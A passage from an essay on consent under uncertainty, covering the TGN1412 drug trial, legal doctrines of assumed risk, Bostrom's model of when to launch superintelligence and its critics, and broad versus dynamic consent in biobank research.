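A low average risk can also mislead when it comes from different kinds of cases. After the disaster, commentators stressed that first trials rarely hurt anyone, and one count for 1992 to 2000 found 171 serious adverse events among 81,471 healthy volunteers, or about 0.2%. But those reassurances rested mainly on trials of ordinary chemical drugs, and there was very little record of testing new antibodies in healthy people. A company that estimates the risk of AI agents from decades of ordinary software would be making a similar mistake.

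The government set up an expert group under Gordon Duff to draw lessons. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* summarised its final advice as centred on sharing information, cautious dosing and access for regulators to independent experts. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group wanted one person to receive the first dose of such a drug, and enough time for a reaction to develop before anyone else received it. It also suggested that drugs acting on the immune system might be better tested first on patients with the disease. According to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*, researchers had chosen the starting dose by working down from the highest dose that did animals no harm, and the group proposed that they also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological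 effect in humans. In a presentation published by the European Medicines Agency, Jennifer Sims put that dose at about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the volunteers received.

The old method relied on monkeys reacting like people. Stebbings, Eastwood and colleagues judge in *After TGN1412* (2012) that the standard safety tests and animal models predicted the reaction poorly. More tests of the same kind might therefore have only added to false confidence. Starting from the smallest active dose is safer because the animal results might be wrong.

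The Royal Statistical Society asked for more disclosure than the sheet had offered. It wanted volunteers to know everything about the design except who gets the placebo, and to receive a separate assessment of the risks, in numbers where possible. Within two months, Britain's medicines regulator began to require an outside expert opinion before approving this type of trial. It also encouraged companies to seek that opinion early enough to influence how they described the risks to volunteers. However, Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* quotes a critic who thought that the Duff group had studied the science but had not investigated how the trial itself was conducted.

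### Disclosure and understanding

A volunteer can receive a full account of the risks and still not understand it. The UK Supreme Court warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature. Dougherty points out in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that studies going back to 1972 have found that patients and trial participants regularly fail to understand basic facts doctors have told them. If valid consent requires understanding these facts, much ordinary medicine takes place without valid consent.

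Philosophers disagree about how much understanding consent requires. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp think a patient must understand the purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives of a treatment, because otherwise she isn't really making the decision. She can have learned these things anywhere, so a patient who is herself a surgeon may not need an explanation. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill regard consent as communication between two people, in which the doctor has to disclose these things and the patient has to understand them. Gopal Sreenivasan asks less of patients. He thinks a trial participant has to know what consenting means and roughly what will happen to him, for example that he will get an injection, and the researchers need only take reasonable steps to explain the rest.

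Dougherty thinks all of these views are too simple and starts from what people owe to someone who is making a choice. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian is injured taking a short cut across the site. The officials can answer that he chose to walk there only if they did enough to warn him. Similarly, a physician who doesn't mention that removing the prostate causes sterility can't rely on the signed consent of a man who would have refused the operation had he known. In general, if you have a duty to help someone decide and he agrees because you failed in that duty, you can't use his agreement to justify what you do to him.

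On this principle, an omission invalidates consent only if it explains why the person agreed. A patient who would have consented anyway can complain that his doctor was negligent, but not that the omission made his consent void. So the missing information about cytokine storms may have invalidated the consent of some of the six men and not others, depending on who would have refused if told.

Dougherty argues for a separate condition on understanding. Consent also fails if a person gives it because she isn't in a good enough position to decide, even if the other side could not have helped her more. The hospital group might therefore do its duty by telling the nurse everything it knows about its plans, and still not get her valid consent to the later steps, because nobody knows enough about them.

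But not every gap in knowledge can count against consent, or nobody could volunteer for the first trial of a drug. Dougherty is inclined to think that people must understand the basic nature of what they permit, but finds the case for this much weaker than other philosophers have thought, because it seems possible to consent to a surprise. Someone who agrees to a surprise birthday outing normally trusts that it will stay within familiar limits. The nurse could perhaps agree to unknown later steps in the same way, but only if she and the group shared some idea of the limits.

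### Telling patients about AI

Doctors already use AI systems to help them choose treatments, often without telling the patient. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a man with prostate cancer whose physician recommends surgery and carefully explains the risks. She doesn't mention that she reached her recommendation using an AI system that had analysed his age, tumour and records.

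Cohen concludes that she would not generally be liable for this under American law. A court might find her liable if the patient had asked about AI, if the system was especially opaque, if it had an outsized role in the final decision, or if she used it to cut costs rather than to improve his health. Cohen isn't certain that a court would do so even in these cases.

Five years later, Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, put more weight on what patients expect. They note that doctors don't usually discuss other decision aids, such as software that reads heart traces. But the legal test is what would matter to a reasonable patient, and they cite surveys suggesting that AI would matter to American adults. In these surveys, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, 63% said it was very true that they would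 want to be notified of its use, and only a third trusted health care systems to use it responsibly.

The surveys are better evidence that people want to know than that they would decide differently. Somebody may dislike AI in medicine and still choose the operation, particularly if a physician he trusts also recommends it. Under Dougherty's principle, his consent would then be valid despite the omission. Dougherty also recognises a duty to be transparent, which can require disclosure even when consent would be valid without it, and the 63% are good evidence for such a duty.

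Patients also learn very little from a notice that a clinic "uses AI". It could refer to software that reads a heart trace or to an agent that makes the decision. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs on request. As Mello explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians check the agent's decisions at first, but it is due to work autonomously soon. A patient who heard about the agent during the first stage might reasonably assume that physicians would always check its decisions. To be properly informed, she would also need to hear about the autonomous stage, either at the start or when it begins.

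### What medical consent relies on

The TGN1412 trial was an extreme case of ignorance, yet the volunteers knew fairly well what the researchers would do to them. Each man would receive one infusion lasting a few minutes, followed by blood tests and weeks of monitoring. The harm could be unexpected, but the procedure had limits, and the researchers could not later give a second drug under the same consent. The nurse at step 1 has no such limits to go by for what comes later.

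The person who takes the risk in a trial also signs the consent form, but that doesn't make every trial acceptable, as the Royal Statistical Society showed with another example. Suppose the limit for the risk of a serious side effect is 1 in 10,000 and a drug carries a risk of 1 in 5,000. If researchers recruit two volunteers and give one of them, chosen at random, a placebo, each faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 when he signs, but the expected number of injuries is the same as if a single volunteer had signed up and taken the drug. The Society therefore wanted a separate judgement of the total harm a trial might do. The hospital group needs such a judgement even more, because its patients bear part of the risk of bad rosters and nobody has consulted them.

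A trial's protocol can also set rules in advance for when to stop. In a model application that European regulators gave companies as a guide, researchers test each dose on three volunteers and follow fixed rules on when to stop increasing it. If the rules work, the next three do not receive a dose that has already proved harmful. TeGenero's protocol divided the volunteers into groups but specified no interval between the men in a group, so it included no pause in which the first man's reaction could have stopped researchers from dosing the sixth. A delegation can have stopping rules too, but the hospital group would have to write them before step 1, when it knows least about what to measure.

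Finally, outsiders review a trial before it starts, and they can refuse it. Britain's regulator can also halt a trial, and it suspended this one the day after the men fell ill. But both the regulator and the ethics committee had approved it. The committee had asked for an immunologist's view and received three replies, and the only one that dealt directly with the design was on TeGenero's headed paper. The hospital's board would be in the same position at step 5, when it depends on the agents for its figures.

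## Consent to a risk and consent to an outcome

A patient who accepts a 1% risk of paralysis in order to have an operation has not agreed to be paralysed. If the surgeon paralysed her on purpose, he could not defend himself by pointing to her signed consent form. But if she is paralysed although nobody made a mistake, she may have lost the right to object to the paralysis, even though she never agreed to it.

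The puzzle goes away once we separate what the surgeon does from what results. He owed it to her to ask before operating and to operate with care, and he did both. He didn't owe her a good result, because no surgeon can promise one. In the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's terms, she had bad option luck, which comes from a gamble that a person could have foreseen and declined, rather than brute luck, which comes from risks a person didn't deliberately take.

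She consented only to the gamble the surgeon described. If the scope of her consent depends on how the evidence should be interpreted, as Dougherty holds, then their conversation shows that she permits careful surgery with a 1% risk, but not that she permits an exhausted surgeon to raise the risk to 3%. If he raises it and she is paralysed, nobody may ever know whether greater care would have prevented the paralysis, but he has still taken a risk with her that she never allowed.

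A patient with no grounds for complaint may still have a claim to help. *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (Simons, 2002) points out that American employers must now compensate workers for a range of injuries even when the employer was not at fault, and can't use the worker's acceptance of the risk as a defense. A hospital group that hands decisions to AI agents could similarly promise to compensate anyone injured by the agents' mistakes, whether or not that person had consented.

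### Which risks a person has accepted

Under the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, no wrong is done to someone who consents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), an influential summary of American law, applies this idea to risk. Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who voluntarily accepts a risk of harm from another person's negligent or reckless conduct can't recover damages for that harm.

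The Restatement illustrates assumption of risk with a man who recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place. One passer-by knows the danger and comes closer to enjoy the show. Another doesn't notice the danger, although a careful person would have. A rocket goes off at the wrong angle and injures them both. The first has assumed the risk and recovers nothing, while the second was only careless and can still sue. A court deciding whether someone assumed a risk has to ask what that particular person knew and understood.

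In the best-known American case, *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), a man broke his kneecap on a Coney Island ride called the Flopper, a moving belt on which people tried to keep their balance. He had watched others tumble before he got on. Judge Benjamin Cardozo overturned the verdict in the rider's favour and wrote that "the timorous may stay at home." But Simons adds a variation in which the operator carelessly provides too little padding and the rider doesn't know it. This rider accepts the risk of falling, but not the added risk from the poor padding.

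Nineteenth-century courts were much less demanding. Some did not require the injured person to have known about the risk, and they treated as voluntary some choices that few people would call free today. In a Massachusetts case of 1900, a worker complained that hatchets might fall from a rack above him. His employer told him to use the racks or leave, and he stayed. When a hatchet fell on him, the court held that he had assumed the risk. Later courts narrowed the doctrine on both points, and many now consider it only as part of deciding how much each side was at fault.

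Simons would keep assumption of risk as a separate defence, if at all, in two kinds of case. In the first, the person prefers the dangerous option to the safe one, like a passenger who urges the driver to speed. In the second, the person asks for help that the other party is free to refuse, like a stranded motorist who begs a drunk driver for a lift. Knowing about a risk and going ahead would not be enough. The nurse who comes to work knowing that the agents sometimes leave a shift short fits neither case. She would rather have a manager check the rosters, and the group can't treat her attendance as permission to stop checking.

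A signed waiver can cover more than assumption of risk does. A member of a private health club may validly give up her right to sue over the club's negligence even if she did not know about the specific risk that later injures her. Courts are less willing to enforce waivers that cover services such as medical care, or reckless or intentional harm. It is also unclear how much moral permission a waiver gives. The American Law Institute describes express consent as ending the other side's duty to take care, so a careless club would do the member no legal wrong. But she may think she has only agreed not to sue. A company that adds a waiver to its terms of service may therefore be protected from lawsuits without having obtained anything its customers would recognise as consent to be harmed.

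### A wrong without a proven injury

Consent to one kind of risk doesn't usually extend to another. This rule comes from the introduction to *Lugenbuhl v. Dowling* in H2O, an online casebook, though teachers sometimes attribute it to the Supreme Court of Louisiana's 1997 decision in the case. The court decided a different point, which is at least as useful here.

Milton Lugenbuhl had three failed hernia repairs before a fourth, with surgical mesh, succeeded. When he needed another repair in 1987, he insisted on mesh. His surgeon, James Dowling, wrote "with Mesh" on the consent form, but decided during the operation that the hernia was too small to need it and closed the wound without it. Some months later, Lugenbuhl developed a much larger hernia. A jury awarded him $300,000.

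The court reduced the award to $5,000, which was for the injury to Lugenbuhl's dignity, privacy and peace of mind. The surgeon did not have to pay for the later hernia, because Lugenbuhl's own medical expert had testified that the missing mesh had nothing to do with it. But Lugenbuhl had made mesh a condition of his consent, and the surgeon had neither used it nor explained why he might have to leave it out.

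The paralysed patient suffers a terrible injury although nobody has wronged her, whereas the surgeon wronged Lugenbuhl without causing any physical injury that he could prove. If the hospital group promises that a manager will read every roster and then quietly ends the practice, it wrongs the nurse in the same way as the surgeon wronged Lugenbuhl, even if the unread rosters turn out to be better.

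Not all American courts compensate this kind of wrong. *Introduction to Informed Consent*, a set of lecture notes from the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, lists "no recovery for dignitary injury" as a general rule. It also says that a patient harmed by a risk her doctor disclosed can't recover damages, even if he didn't mention many others.

### A gamble, a list, or whatever happens

What a person can accept in advance depends on how much anyone knows. Suppose the hospital group has tested its agents and tells the nurse that one draft roster in 200 leaves a shift short. If she agrees, she has consented to a risk with stated odds. When a shift is left short, she has no grounds to complain about the odds, as long as the group reported them honestly and didn't later make them worse.

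Now suppose the group can list what might happen, such as managers no longer checking or staff forgetting how to build a roster, but nobody knows how likely any of it is. The nurse can still consent to that set of possibilities. The law of assumed risk allows for this, since nobody told the rider on the Flopper the odds. One sensible way for her to decide is to ask whether she could live with the worst item on the list. Her agreement depends on the group knowing no more than she does. If it later finds that managers nearly always stop checking within a year, it has to tell her, because she agreed to something that might happen and it is now almost certain.

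With unawareness, nobody has a complete list of the possible outcomes. If the nurse also agrees to the later steps, she agrees to whatever happens, and it is harder to say whether that counts as consent.

The case for calling it consent starts from her authority over her own affairs. She knows the list may be incomplete, and she may judge that the likely benefits are worth the risk. Health-club members give up claims over risks they haven't thought of, and people marry and emigrate without knowing everything that may follow. Even after TGN1412, few people conclude that nobody can ever consent to the first trial of a drug. Refusing to accept a competent adult's consent because the future is uncertain would deny her control over a large part of her life.

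The case for calling it surrender is that consent normally has limits. Someone who lends a car can object if the driver goes beyond what they allowed. The nurse agreed to "whatever happens", so she could never say that the hospital group had broken their agreement. She has given up the power to object, even to things she would have refused at once had anyone mentioned them. When one of those things happens, it is also odd to call it option luck, since she had no chance to foresee it and decline. It looks more like brute luck, even though she signed the agreement.

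Medicine once relied on a similar general acceptance of risk. According to the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, the law used to presume that patients knew treatment was risky and had judged it less risky than their illness, whatever form the risk took. That made some sense when the only choice was whether to be treated. Once a patient could choose among several treatments, accepting "the risks of medicine" no longer showed which one she would have picked, and courts began to require doctors to describe particular risks.

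Both sides have a point, because "whatever happens" can refer to consequences or to acts. Volunteers in a drug trial accept unknown consequences of a known act, which is still consent. The nurse who accepts all later steps also accepts unknown acts, which is better described as surrender. She can turn it back into consent by setting limits that don't require her to predict what the agents will do. For example, she might agree to anything they do with rosters but nothing that affects hiring or pay, so any surprises would be confined to rosters.

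Letting someone else decide can be reasonable. A patient who asks her doctor to decide until she says otherwise has chosen someone she trusts and can take back the power to decide. A person who can neither choose someone she trusts nor take back that power has very little protection left.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers whether people should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if it might kill everyone. Critics have likened building it to Russian roulette. He thinks this comparison is wrong because it assumes that people who don't play are safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will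 certainly die without the operation.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have on average about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if the chance of survival times the years gained by survivors is greater than the years people already have:

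(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The chance of survival has to be above 40/1,400, or about 2.9%, so *x* has to be below about 97%. A launch with a 95% chance of killing everyone would still raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 70.

The algebra is correct, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. Under those assumptions, the launch either kills everyone immediately or succeeds completely, with no intermediate outcome and none worse than death. Only people alive today count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, so the loss of all later generations isn't counted. A year of life has the same value whether it comes next year or in the year 3000. The only alternative to launching now is never to launch.

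The limit depends heavily on these assumptions. The first two rows of this table follow from the condition above. The other two rows cover the same choice between now and never, but use the paper's formula for discounting, which gives less weight to later years.

| What the calculation assumes | Risk at which launching stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after success | 97% |
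| 60 years of life after success | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life afterwards twice as good | 72% |

Bostrom also doubts that people value long lives in proportion to their length. Few would accept a coin toss that either killed them immediately or doubled their remaining years and added one more. Under the simple condition, someone with 40 years left should accept, because half of 81 years is more than 40. If the value of a lifespan grew only with the square root of its length, the limit would fall from 97% to 83%.

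His later models replace the choice between launching now and never launching with a choice of launch date. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. With no discounting, his formula puts the best launch date about 8.8 years away, when the risk is still 32%. In most of his cases the best delay is short. He thinks a pause would do most good after the system exists and before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, for example by driving the work to less careful developers. He states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

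### Who is the patient?

In an ordinary operation, the patient who takes the risk also decides, whereas the planner in the model works out what is best for existing people on average without asking them. A defender of the model can reply that a calculation can inform a choice without replacing it. Heart patients want someone to work out the odds before they decide, and people who think the public should vote on superintelligence still need to know what the vote is about.

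This is a good defence of doing the arithmetic, but the surgery analogy makes the decision look more like a private medical choice than it is, because a single operation would be performed on about eight billion patients. Bostrom recognises that their interests differ, and that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch. Under his discounting formula, at 3% a year, a person who can expect another 5 years gains from launching now rather than never if the risk is below about 87%. For someone who can expect another 75 years, the limit is about 29%. At a risk of 50%, the operation is a good bet for the first person but not for the second, and a surgeon may not operate on one patient because another would benefit.

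People also care about more than how long they themselves live. The paper suggests that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since the young want their grandparents to live and grandparents want the young to be safe. That argument covers only people who already exist. Someone might also refuse because she wants humanity to continue after her death, a reason the model leaves out by design.

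In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", an omission he calls elitist. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that the model describes what people want. He suspects that most people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, but researchers could test it. He doesn't think the disclaimer about policy answers his objection, because he holds thinkers responsible for which questions they choose to publish on first.

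An earlier paper, Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), considers more carefully what consent could mean here. It opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, but who at least asks his passengers first. Häggström accepts that the medical model of consent doesn't transfer easily to projects that affect everyone, since each person would hold a veto. He asks instead for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

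Medical consent law offers a way to separate the two questions. In *Lugenbuhl*, the Supreme Court of Louisiana held that a patient may refuse treatment for any reason. But to recover damages for a physical injury, he must normally show that a reasonable patient would have refused if properly informed. What a reasonable patient would choose therefore affects the damages a doctor owes but doesn't give the doctor permission to operate. Bostrom's model is best understood as evidence about that reasonable patient. It shows that somebody who cares mainly about living longer and accepts its assumptions could rationally agree to a very high risk, but it can't show that anyone has agreed.

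Bostrom says in a note that *x* could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a plan that is certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and give the other four 1,400 years each would pass the test, because it raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would think that this made the killings permissible. One can answer that deliberately killing people differs from taking a risk with a new technology, and that a disaster shared by all at least affects everyone equally. Those may be good answers, but they rely on moral considerations that are not in the formula.

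### Odds that nobody knows

A heart surgeon can tell a patient how many people have died in similar operations. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, and as Häggström notes, there are no reliable estimates of the probability that releasing new AI models will cause a catastrophe. One of Bostrom's models starts with seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and treats them as equally likely. He uses it to show the value of testing, which lets a decision-maker launch sooner if the results are good and wait if they are bad. A person asked to consent on that basis would be accepting a list of possibilities that is probably incomplete and has no dependable odds.

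There may also be no single operation to consent to. Bostrom accepts that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments, and expects his main points to carry over. His calculation of the benefits may carry over more easily than the consent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns that a company that applied such a limit separately to each new model would soon create a total risk far above it. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly below one half. Someone who agreed to the first release because 2% seemed tolerable would not have agreed to the other 34 by doing so.

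## Broad and dynamic consent in biobank research

A biobank stores blood, tissue and health data that researchers can use for many different studies. Scientists may still be working with a donor's blood decades later, in studies that nobody had thought of when she gave it. Like the nurse at step 1, she has to decide whether to allow later acts that nobody can describe to her. Ethicists have argued about this since the 1990s, and some biobanks now have records of what their donors did when they got more choice.

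### Why biobanks stopped asking about every study

Researchers who test a treatment normally ask each volunteer for consent before each study. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) explains why this rule suits biobanks badly. A biobank may supply samples to dozens or hundreds of new studies a year, often keeps them for decades, and recruits donors before anyone has planned most of the research. With 13,000 donors and 100 new studies a year, it would have to send 1.3 million requests annually. Some donors would have moved, and others would have dementia. If those who answered differed from those who didn't, the results would be biased. Donors who kept getting requests might also stop reading them and agree out of habit, which researchers call consent fatigue.

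Many people may not answer even a single request for consent. In Sweden, researchers invited 2,244 patients and relatives by letter to register their consent online for a study of rare diseases. According to *Implementing electronic informed consent in rare disease genomics*, 18.6% did so, compared with 94% of a smaller group in a separate programme. The gap suggests that response rates depend heavily on who asks and how, but a biobank can't assume that most people will answer a letter.

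Biobanks and ethicists have therefore developed several other kinds of consent. This table lists them from the narrowest permission to the widest. Dynamic and meta consent are near the narrow end because a donor can use them to insist on separate requests, though she can also choose broader consent.

| Kind of consent | What the donor permits | When the biobank asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described study | Before every study |
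| Dynamic | Whatever she has currently selected in an online account | As often as her settings require |
| Meta | Single studies in some categories, a broad range in others, as she decides | Before each study in the categories she wants to judge herself |
| Tiered | The categories she ticks, such as cancer research | When a study falls outside those categories |
| Broad | A range of future studies within stated limits and under stated governance | When the limits or the governance change fundamentally |
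| Blanket | Any use at all | Never |

No agreed point separates broad consent from blanket consent, according to *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022). Dutch ethics boards generally reject blanket consent and require biobanks to specify a research area, according to *Governing the research-care divide in clinical biobanking*.

Tiered consent is a compromise that depends on its categories staying clear for decades. Mikkelsen and colleagues point out that much research at public institutions now involves private partners, so a biobank often can't tell whether a study counts as "public research only". They also imagine a donor who permits cancer research and assumes it won't involve cloning human tissue. If cloning later becomes a standard technique in cancer research, the biobank will probably use her samples for it, because it recorded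 her choice but not her reasons. Like the patient who kept quiet about Scottish syringes, she didn't mention her condition, but she may never have realised she had one. The number of options on the form can also influence what people decide, according to studies cited in the review *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*.

### The case for broad consent

In 2006, Mats Hansson and colleagues argued that broad consent is acceptable if the biobank handles personal information safely, donors are free to withdraw, and an ethics review board approves new research. Supporters add that under these conditions the risk to each donor is low and the benefit to medicine is high, and that deciding to support research in general is also an autonomous choice.

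Critics reply that nobody can be informed about studies that don't exist yet. Manson, who compared consent to lending a car, answers them in *The ethics of biobanking*. He argues that all consent is consent to types of action, because nobody specifies every detail of what they permit. For example, a volunteer in an ordinary study doesn't have to consent again when the laboratory hires a new researcher. On this view, broad consent differs from specific consent only in degree. It differs from blanket consent because it restricts what people may do with the samples and who may do it.

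Manson also considers the objection that donors have a right to control their samples. He agrees, but compares this right to that of a camera's owner, who can lend her camera on condition that nobody uses it in the rain but can't order the borrower to take particular photographs. Similarly, a donor can refuse or limit access to her samples but can't insist that the biobank study a disease that interests her. Donors may still want more say than broad consent gives them. In a Latvian survey, *Public awareness of and attitudes towards research biobanks in Latvia*, most respondents preferred to hear about each study, although the country's biobanks use broad consent. Manson answers that preferring something doesn't give participants a right to it, since they might also prefer to receive a free laptop. That seems correct, but a biobank that ignores what donors want may find it harder to recruit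 them.

Mikkelsen and colleagues give a different argument, based on risk. Once a biobank has a donor's blood, the main danger to her is that somebody will leak or steal information about her. How likely this is depends much more on how the biobank stores and shares data than on any particular study. A donor could therefore read a hundred study descriptions and learn very little about her main risk, which a good broad consent form would explain once. Wiertz and Boldt think this argument reduces self-determination to avoiding harm, when people may also care which purposes they support. A pacifist could object to weapons researchers using her samples even if her data were perfectly safe.

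In *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, the bioethicist Bjørn Hofmann rejected the whole defence. He argued that the usual conditions for broad consent are either too strict to allow any research or too weak to deal with the important problems. He may have in mind conditions such as safe handling. Hardly any biobank with detailed genetic data could guarantee that nobody would ever identify a donor. Most could meet a requirement to take reasonable care, but that would not protect the pacifist against a use she would reject. Hofmann feared that broad consent could hide such problems and damage trust in research, though he accepted that people can authorise future research on what they donate.

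### When a biobank has to ask again

Broad consent is easier to defend as consent to a framework. The donor accepts the biobank's aims, its main conditions for using samples, its governance and how all this affects her. A new study that fits the framework needs no new permission. If the biobank changes the framework fundamentally, it must ask for her consent again. Three developments in biobank research show how this test works.

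The first is whole-genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of a person's DNA instead of selected parts. If donors agreed to genetic research, a better method doesn't change its aims. But a whole genome can reveal disease risks that nobody was looking for, including risks to the donor's relatives, and it makes the donor easier to identify. If the biobank had promised donors that nobody could trace their samples, sequencing would change what participation means for them, and the biobank should ask for consent again.

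Whether data sharing leaves the consent framework intact depends on who keeps control of the data. Sending coded data to a foreign university under the same rules leaves the framework intact, but putting the data in a database that other institutions manage may not, because the biobank's own committee no longer decides who uses it. The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study, a large health study in northern Italy, asks participants about these two kinds of sharing separately. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, report that 42 of 13,389 participants refused to share data with research partners, while 190 refused to share it through databases. Both numbers are small, but some participants clearly saw a difference between the two kinds of sharing.

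Commercial use may also require new consent if donors thought they were helping a public hospital. Australian researchers offered patients in a study of genetic heart conditions an online consent tool called CTRL. Of the 91 people who registered, 75 allowed universities to use their samples and data, but only 41 allowed companies to (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of CTRL*). At least 34 people therefore allowed university use but not company use, and their permission for university research would have been a poor guide to their views on companies.

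A biobank can avoid asking donors for consent again by describing its framework vaguely. If its stated aim is "health research", almost no change will count as fundamental. The test therefore protects donors only if the original description excludes some uses and someone other than the researchers who want the samples decides whether a new use fits.

### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai, a Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, have high rates of diabetes. In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began collecting blood from members of the tribe, who understood that the research was about diabetes. The written consent form was broader and covered behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors. Some members found these topics stigmatising, and the migration research contradicted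 the tribe's account of its origins.

In 2003 a member of the tribe learned about the other studies at a student's presentation at the university, and the tribe sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. Because the parties settled, no court decided what the consent covered.

Read literally, the consent form may have covered the schizophrenia research. But Dougherty holds that scope depends on how one should interpret all the evidence, and if he is right, the conversations about diabetes matter as much as the form. Even on a literal reading, the form did not cover research on migration, since migration isn't a disorder. Safe storage would not have helped the Havasupai, because they objected to what researchers studied. This supports Wiertz and Boldt's reply to the argument from risk.

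### Broad consent in law

In the United States, the revised Common Rule allows broad consent to the storage and reuse of identifiable samples and information. Researchers have to describe the types of research they may carry out. Unless they plan to tell participants about each study, they also have to warn them that they won't hear the details and might have refused some of the studies. This is more candid than the warning about "currently unforeseeable" risks, because participants learn that they may be permitting research they would object to.

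European data protection law is less clear. Recital 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) states that people should be able to consent to certain areas of research, because scientists often can't fully identify the purpose of their research when they collect data. A recital helps to interpret the law but isn't binding. Wiertz and Boldt report that scholars still disagree about whether the regulation allows traditional broad consent. Consent may not always be necessary, since the GDPR has separate provisions for public interest and scientific research.

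### Making broad consent "deep"

Mikkelsen and colleagues accept that ordinary broad consent is inadequate. They think consent to a biobank should meet three criteria: donors should learn about the relevant risks, be able to judge whether the research fits their values, and be protected for as long as they participate. Broad consent does well on the first criterion, partly because a biobank that asks only once can have a proper conversation with each donor. It does badly on the other two. Many donors will forget that they are in a biobank, and the right to withdraw is then of little use to them.

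The proposal, called deep broad consent, adds two safeguards. Before each study, the biobank's administrators or an ethics board check whether donors' consent covers it. This check is separate from the usual ethics review of whether the study is acceptable in general. The biobank also keeps donors informed about its work for as long as it has their samples.

The proposal would probably have prevented the migration research on Havasupai blood, because a reviewer could have compared the study with the consent form. It would do less for the donor who objects to cloning, because no reviewer could know about her objection. She would have to notice a mention of cloning in a newsletter and withdraw.

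### How dynamic consent works

Dynamic consent replaces a single signature with an online account. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, describe a system in which a donor sets her preferences for different kinds of research. For example, she might give broad consent to university research, ask to hear about each commercial study, and switch off all messages while she is ill. The software attaches her choices to her data and samples in machine-readable form, so any laboratory that receives them also receives her conditions. When researchers propose a study, the software selects donors who are willing to take part. A donor can withdraw from one type of research alone, whereas many biobanks only let her stay or leave altogether.

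Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, defended broad consent against this proposal. They worried that dynamic consent could encourage the therapeutic misconception, in which participants mistake research for treatment. They also objected that it leaves ethical review to individual donors, who have only a summary and a few spare minutes, whereas an ethics committee can question the researchers and consult experts. The Ethics Blog (2013), from Uppsala University, added that researchers could come and go while hundreds of thousands of donors spent the rest of their lives approving studies. Steinsbekk and colleagues still thought biobanks could adopt dynamic consent's modern forms of communication while keeping broad consent.

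In response to the complaint about constant requests, Kaye and colleagues say that donors can choose broad consent and ask not to receive updates. This deals with the burden, but it also means that dynamic consent is not really an alternative to broad consent. Mikkelsen and colleagues similarly argue that an online platform has to obtain some particular kind of consent, and if it obtains specific consent, it will have many of specific consent's drawbacks. They also note that nobody can check whether a donor who decides at home is under pressure from her family.

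Bruns and Winkler make the most fundamental criticism in *Medical research with human samples and health data*, where they question whether dynamic consent respects autonomy better than broad consent does. If donors know too little under broad consent, the biobank can send them more information without asking for more decisions. Bruns and Winkler doubt that more choices would fix a lack of control, because a choice can be random or badly thought out, and they argue that dynamic consent treats such choices as autonomous. They are also open to an opt-out system, in which researchers may use samples and data for certain purposes unless the person has refused.

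The first half of Bruns and Winkler's argument is persuasive. The second half is harder to accept if, as Manson holds, consent is a personal power that people may use on a whim, because a donor who refuses a study for a silly reason has still refused. But Bruns and Winkler could answer that a biobank must respect refusals but need not offer a new chance to refuse every month. If consent requires an outward act, a person who has never heard of their opt-out system hasn't consented by staying silent. Good governance and the value of the research might still justify such a system, but consent would not.

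### What participants did with the choice

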